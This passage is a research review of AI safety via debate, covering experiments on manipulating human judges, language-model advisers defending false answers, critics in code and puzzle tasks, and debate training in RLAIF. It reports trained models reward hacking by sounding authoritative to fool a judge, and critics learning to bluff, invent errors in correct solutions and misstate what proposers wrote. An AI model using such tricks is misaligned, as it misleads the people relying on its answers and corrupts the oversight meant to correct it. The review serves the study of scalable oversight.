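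The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. They used four methods: returning to an early framing of the case, committing logical fallacies, adding technical jargon, and making the speeches longer. Half of the rewritten debates helped the side accusing the culprit, and half the other side. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect.

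The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. A side that would normally win half its debates would win nearly 59% of them. The estimates for the four rewriting methods ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The largest was for length, but those speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which may explain part of the effect.

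Two features of the study's design limit what it shows about debate. First, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out that a piece of jargon meant nothing or that a conclusion didn't follow. Second, they tested every rewritten debate on six language models, kept it only if at least one model shifted towards the manipulated side and none shifted away, and regenerated those that failed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of manipulation that was selected for its effect on models and that the opponent didn't answer.

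The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side on their own chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. This suggests that an opponent who pointed out the manipulation might remove much of its effect, but people who notice manipulation may also be better judges in general.

The manipulation can also help an honest debater, and the experiment included no debates in which both sides used it. If training taught both debaters the same tricks, the effects might cancel out. But the tricks would still make the verdict depend less on the evidence, and the developer would be rewarding both models for manipulating people.

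Judges chose correctly 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but that side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder to judge. Overall, judges were right only about half the time, although they had read arguments from both sides.

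Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited things like motive or opportunity. Physical evidence may work somewhat like a quotation, because a judge can weigh it without deciding which debater to trust. Alternatively, the easier stories may have had more of it.

### Advice from one side only

Debate would depend much less on an opponent if true claims were naturally more convincing than false ones. The truth advantage is the extra success a persuader has when arguing for a true claim. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured it in four experiments with unopposed advisers.

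Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to defend an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, even if it was false.

The first experiment's main test used questions participants were unsure about. When the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 76% of the time if it was right and 82% if it was wrong, a difference that was not significant. The second experiment also found no advantage for a correct adviser on questions like these.

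True claims did better in the fourth experiment, which used questions that participants had answered with high confidence. A language model succeeded 78% of the time with the truth and 63% with a falsehood, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with the truth and 33% with a falsehood. They were less persuasive than the model overall, and their success rate fell more when they argued for a falsehood.

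Jones and colleagues then combined 677 conversations in which a participant's trust in the model could not have depended on whether its current claim was true. True claims won 81% of the time and false ones 71%. The estimated advantage of true claims was only about one percentage point among participants who had been 50% confident, but about 17 points among those who had been 90% confident. Most of this came from people who were confident and right, because they were much harder to talk out of their answers. They used what they knew to resist a false argument, as an opponent would in a debate.

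A judge who doesn't know the subject of a debate is more like the unsure participants, and may be no more inclined to believe the truth than the falsehood until the honest debater gives them a reason to.

Some false answers were hard to defend even without an opponent. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, which anyone can check by doubling the day 9 amount. Language models that had to argue for day 5 admitted the error in 54% of conversations. Across all the questions, models abandoned their position in 8% of conversations where it was false, and in only one of 1,467 where it was true. This is a small advantage for truth of the kind Irving and colleagues had in mind, but it depended heavily on the question and the model. GPT-5 never abandoned its position in 702 conversations, although by then the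 researchers had removed the sourdough question.

Participants also found it difficult to learn from experience that an adviser was unreliable. In the third experiment, some had an adviser that defended the wrong answer four times in a row, then tried to talk them out of a correct answer they were confident about. It succeeded 21% of the time with participants who had seen the correct answer after each earlier conversation, and 48% of the time with those who had not. The correct answers acted as refutations that nobody could dispute, whereas in a debate the refutation comes from an opponent, whom the judge may not believe.

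### Whether showing a flaw is enough

The persuasion experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues cannot show whether refuting a falsehood works, because in one the opponent could not respond to the manipulation and in the other there was no opponent. They do show that an honest debater may face a judge who is influenced by style and who, when unsure, finds a falsehood as convincing as the truth.

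The debates that Carro and colleagues ran are closer to a test of refutation, because the honest debater could answer each false claim. But judges could check those answers only against their own knowledge. When a judge chose the wrong answer, there is no way to tell whether the honest debater missed the false claim or identified it and wasn't believed. Accuracy was about 59%, compared with about 84% in the science fiction debates, as one would expect if showing a flaw is much harder without verified evidence. But the two studies also used different debaters, judges and questions, so the lack of verified quotations may account for only part of the gap.

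Michael and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they examined why judges made mistakes. Judges were wrong in 16% of debates, and in nearly half of those the honest debater had overlooked something important. The honest debater therefore presented the important evidence and still lost in at most about 9% of debates, and in some of those the judge had stopped too soon. So when a flaw was in a text that the debaters could quote, finding it was at least as much of an obstacle as getting the judge to recognise it.

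## Whether model judges reward true objections or false ones

Training by debate needs far more verdicts than people can give, so another language model usually acts as the judge. The judge can accept a wrong answer because nobody showed it the flaw, or reject a correct answer because the proposer failed to refute a false objection.

Debate had mixed effects on the model judges that Carro and colleagues tested. Experiments on code and mathematics give more evidence about the reasons, because the researchers know which answers are right and can count each kind of mistake.

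### Early tests with model judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found no consistent benefit from debate. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller in that paper's mathematics, coding and logic tasks than in earlier debates about hidden texts.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, went back to hidden texts and trained a model by having it debate against itself. They used a variant of direct preference optimisation, which compares pairs of outputs and shifts the model towards the better one. The judge became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled, and *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, reports that debate was the only protocol where this gain was significant. The team also trained a calibrated judge,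 meaning one whose stated probabilities match how often it is right. In earlier work, a model judge had accepted a lone consultant's answer about 90% of the time.

In those debates, a debater could answer a false objection by quoting the story. Code and mathematics problems have no source text to quote, so the judge has to check the reasoning.

### Critics with no reason to invent flaws

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposer's answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The judge was always weaker than the debaters. For example, Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5% of the puzzles on its own, judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5%.

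They scored the judges by macro-F1, which combines two measures for each label a judge can give. For the label "correct", they are:

- **Precision:** the share of the answers labelled correct that really are correct.
- **Recall:** the share of the correct answers that the judge labels correct.

The F1 score for a label is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 70 out of 100 answers are correct, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate. Its F1 score is 82% for "correct" but zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 41%.

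Debate beat open consultancy in three of the five debater-judge pairings. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge had checked the answer itself when its verdict was correct.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, points | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
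| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points but was still statistically significant. The gains in the last two rows were not statistically significant. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant still worked less well than debate, so extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

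Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge treats objections as claims to check. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at telling them apart, and the critic paired with Qwen3-4B was only 0.7 points better. When a critic joined the discussion, the gpt-oss judge checked much less often and tended to summarise the objection instead. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either condition would be enough alone.

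Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, their rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while their rate of rejecting correct ones hardly changed. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat its mistake, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

The critics seldom invented objections. When they erred, they mostly approved wrong answers, especially in the puzzles. But they had little to gain from inventing objections, because they were free to agree with the proposer and nobody had trained them to win. A reader of the team's online post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, objected that this was not adversarial debate and sounded like "a scaffolded grader". The team agreed that it was not adversarial.

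Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether or not they read the later speeches. Rebuttals let the proposer expose false objections, but these debates may have contained too few of them for that to matter.

### Training a model to convince a judge

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, each gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model acts as the judge and gives the score. Exploiting the judge during this training is a form of reward hacking, in which a model's scores rise while its answers get worse.

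In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic makes a judge harder to exploit. They trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school mathematics competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems alone. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

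Each debate went as follows.

1. The proposer wrote a solution and a final answer.
2. The critic read the solution and wrote a short criticism.
3. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.
4. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. With six votes out of eight, the proposer got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

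The same model played both roles and learned from both. In the comparison runs, the judge read the solution without any criticism. In one more run, an answer checker replaced the judge, which gave a rough upper limit on what a perfectly reliable reward could achieve. In all the other runs, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no connection with the truth:

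MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. Suppose there are 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. A judge that accepts 90 of the correct answers and 40 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.52. If the proposer learns to persuade the judge to accept 80 of the wrong answers, the MCC falls to 0.14.

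Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The proposer's reward kept rising while its answers became less accurate, because it had learned to sound authoritative and to use other tricks that worked on the judge. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

Peak accuracy on problems held back from training was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% with verified rewards. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the run without it and the run with verified rewards. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that peak accuracy was higher with debate than without it. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

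Two percentage points is a small gain, and debate took more training steps to reach its peak accuracy. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near the peak afterward. A developer without an answer key sees only the judge's scores, so in the runs without a critic, they would have seen the reward rise and had no reason to stop training.

A further test with a smaller training set may help explain why exploitation is so persistent. The model's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than its mathematical skill did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar errors on many problems, while each problem needs its own mathematics. A dishonest debater can therefore reuse a trick with almost no extra work, but an honest one has to work out each new problem.

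### What a word limit costs an honest critic

In preliminary runs, the critic had no length limit. Its criticisms grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long responses. This resembles the Gish Gallop, except that the critic gained from length even when the answer it attacked was correct.

Kenton and colleagues responded by setting limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and reducing the critic's reward when it exceeded them. Training then remained stable. They think that without a restriction like this, debate training with current models probably leads to judge exploitation by default. So their debates succeeded partly because of a rule that the original proposal did not specify in this form.

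The limit can also leave an honest critic without enough room to explain a flaw it has found. A critic can say in a few words that a solution counted the same case twice, but it may need far more to show that a counting method works for small numbers and fails for large ones, especially if the judge has never seen the method.

A longer limit had mixed results for honest critics too. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and emphatic and sometimes dominated the debate, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues want to find other ways to balance the game, or to use judges strong enough to read longer criticisms without being swayed by their length.

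### Criticising a correct answer

The critic in these debates earned a higher reward whenever the judge rejected the answer, even if the answer was correct. Under most versions of its instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later. A critic instructed to argue against every solution ended up behaving the same way, so the reward mattered more than the instructions.

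The critic learned two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. It also objected to ambiguous wording, for example about whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These small, largely irrelevant objections sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

False objections worked better when the researchers weakened the judge. They turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve a problem alone. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, including false claims about what the proposer had written, and these easily swayed the judge. The weakened judge's MCC was much less stable than the normal judge's.

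Giving the proposer a rebuttal undid much of this damage. The judge went back to discussing the mathematics, and the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference in early tests. This fits the results of Elasky and colleagues, whose critics rarely bluffed and whose rebuttals added nothing. Rebuttals seem to be worth adding mainly when a critic makes false objections that the judge would otherwise believe. However, the proposer's rebuttals did not rely only on honest argument, since they also became more emphatic and accusatory.

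Kenton and colleagues then told the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it did, and it sometimes revealed the instruction by mistake. After training, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, with a peak accuracy close to a normal proposer's. They suggest that a correct solution was the easier way to win. This gives some support to Irving and colleagues' central claim, although prompting a model to mislead is a much milder test than using one that has learned to deceive.

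The critic's behaviour supports the opposite conclusion. When the researchers told it to mislead the weakened judge, it invented errors in correct solutions, and training did not stop this. The rules reward a critic only for persuading the judge that an answer is wrong, so it cannot win honestly against a correct answer, whereas a proposer can always win honestly by finding the right answer.

Another experiment tested separately whether a critic could recognize wrong answers and whether it could convince the judge that they were wrong. The researchers trained the critic with the answer key, on solutions from a fixed proposer. When they rewarded it for classifying the solutions correctly, it learned to do so fairly well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, and the judge's verdicts may have been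 too inconsistent or too hard to change for the critic to learn much from them. Still, the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones but had trouble getting that knowledge across to the judge.

### Why another team's critics learned to bluff

In a concurrent experiment with a similar game, the critic exploited the judge more as debate training went on. It learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The proposer's accuracy still rose.

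Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to problem difficulty. The other team used easier problems, which its model could already mostly solve and judge, and then limited the length of the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models and updated all of their parameters.

Easy problems could encourage spurious objections because they leave a critic few wrong solutions to attack. If 90% of solutions are correct, a critic that attacks only the wrong ones can win at most 10% of its debates, and any further wins have to come from attacking correct solutions. If only two-thirds are correct, the same critic can win up to a third of its debates. This explanation is plausible but untested. The experiments also differed in their judges and in how much a critic could write, and nobody has changed these features one at a time.

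The proposer kept improving despite the bad judge, which is possible if the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. For example, a judge that accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones rejects most correct work, but a correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average, so training favours it. A developer who wants only better answers could tolerate this for a while, but the critic couldn't be used to warn people about real flaws, because it gives the same warning about everything.

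In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same dynamics without training a model. It generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each criticism. It then simulated optimisation by choosing the solutions the judge scored highest, or the criticisms that most lowered a solution's score. This let the group strengthen the proposer and the critic separately, at a cost of about $500 per question. It used only 28 questions, covering programming, grid puzzles and formal mathematical proofs.

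On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but made its answers less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this. Choosing the most damaging criticism instead of an ordinary one barely changed accuracy on any of the three tasks. Rebuttals improved results on programming and puzzles but worsened them on the formal proofs.

If Arcadia is right, most of the benefit comes from having a critic at all, and developers could avoid training it to win. But in preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not learn alongside the proposer brought no improvement over having no critic. The two methods could easily give different results. Arcadia selected the best of a fixed set of responses to each question, so its critics could not develop a trick on one question and reuse it on another. Its proposer may also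 have faced too little pressure for a stronger critic to matter, and the effects of strengthening the critic were too noisy to rule out a small benefit.

### Counterexamples

Arcadia's critics were most convincing when they could find a counterexample, meaning an input on which the program gives the wrong result. Finding one was close to the limit of what the critics could do. On five of the ten programming questions, more optimisation helped the critic find counterexamples. On another, even the strongest critic never found one, and optimising the critic made the results worse.

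One published example also shows how little the judge may check. A program had to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point in a star-shaped network, and it used a formula that matched the question's sample answer. One criticism included several small test cases, none of which showed a mismatch, but still concluded that the formula must be wrong. The judge gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right.

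A stronger criticism used a network with a centre and two arms, each one step long. The formula gives 6 steps, and the critic said the right number was 4. The judge then put the proposer's chances at zero. The formula does fail for this network, but the right number is 5. The walk takes one step to reach the end of one arm and another four, on average, to reach the end of the other. The weaker criticism had also used this network, but with the answer miscalculated as 6, so it showed no mismatch.

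The judge reached the right verdict, but it rewarded a critic who supported a true conclusion with a false calculation. A judge that accepts such a calculation could just as easily accept an invented counterexample to a correct program. Arcadia's judge had to answer with a single word, without first working through the numbers, but letting a judge reason at length made little difference to the programming results overall.

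False objections can also hurt an honest critic. To save money, Arcadia Alignment turned off the critic's private reasoning, so it had to look for flaws while writing. It would often claim a flaw, find that the claim was wrong, and try others before identifying a real one. Arcadia reports that by then the judge treated everything the critic wrote as suspect. A critic that can check its ideas privately avoids this problem, but the checking takes computation that a critic that bluffs doesn't need.

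### When the debaters are much stronger than the judge

Developers may eventually need judges to supervise models far more capable than they are. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of success changes with this gap. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If the overseer has a rating of E_G and its opponent a rating of E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

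p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Engels and colleagues gave each model a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They also rated each model separately as a judge and as a debater, based on how often judges reached the right verdict. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11.

More capable models were better judges, and judges were no more likely to make mistakes when the debaters were more capable. This held on three of four sets of questions, while on the fourth neither rating changed much. The result is encouraging, but lying could still get easier as models improve, because greater skill also helps the honest debater and the two effects can cancel out.

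Engels and colleagues then estimated the success rate for a 400-point gap in general ability. They allowed for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and every step has to succeed. The estimated rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games they tested. But random play almost never wins those other games, whereas a judge who picks a side at random is right in 50% of debates, so debate was barely better than chance at that gap. The estimated rates fell further for stronger opponents.

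This forecast extends straight lines fitted to older models, and a general rating may not measure the abilities a judge needs. The puzzle debates suggest that the size of the gap isn't decisive by itself. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet debate improved its verdicts by 14 points. When the critic said that the proposer's rule failed on one of the example grids, the judge could check that grid without having to find the correct rule itself.

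### Questions without an answer key

In mathematics and code, researchers can use an answer key to see when a judge starts accepting wrong answers, even if the reward is rising. They can also tell whether a critic knew that an answer was wrong. The key itself still needs checking. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that machine-made labels were often wrong, and the team abandoned three sets of problems for this reason. If the key marks a wrong answer as correct, a true objection to that answer counts as false. Debate transcripts helped the team find places where the tests for a programming problem didn't match its instructions.

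On an open-ended question, an objection is often neither clearly true nor clearly false. Suppose a proposer plans a study with 200 volunteers and the critic says the sample is too small. Whether it is too small depends on how large an effect the researchers expect and how much uncertainty they can accept. The objection may also be true but unimportant. The closest examples in the mathematics debates were complaints about ambiguous wording, which the judge could usually dismiss by working through the problem. A judge of the study plan can't calculate whether an objection is serious enough to reject the plan.

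Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones in such cases. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will point out problems a judge would miss, such as a hidden flaw in an experiment's design, but have not tested this. Arcadia thinks that if debate training fails on checkable problems, it will almost certainly fail on vaguer ones. Success on checkable problems is therefore necessary, but it gives limited reassurance about vaguer ones. The debates were also too short to show much about obfuscated arguments.

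The mathematics experiments may have been unusually hard on honest critics in one way, though. The judge had to rule on the final answer, which can be right even if a step in the solution is wrong. So even after a critic found a false step, the judge might have to solve the problem again from the beginning. By contrast, a judge can reject a research plan for one fatal flaw without writing a better plan.
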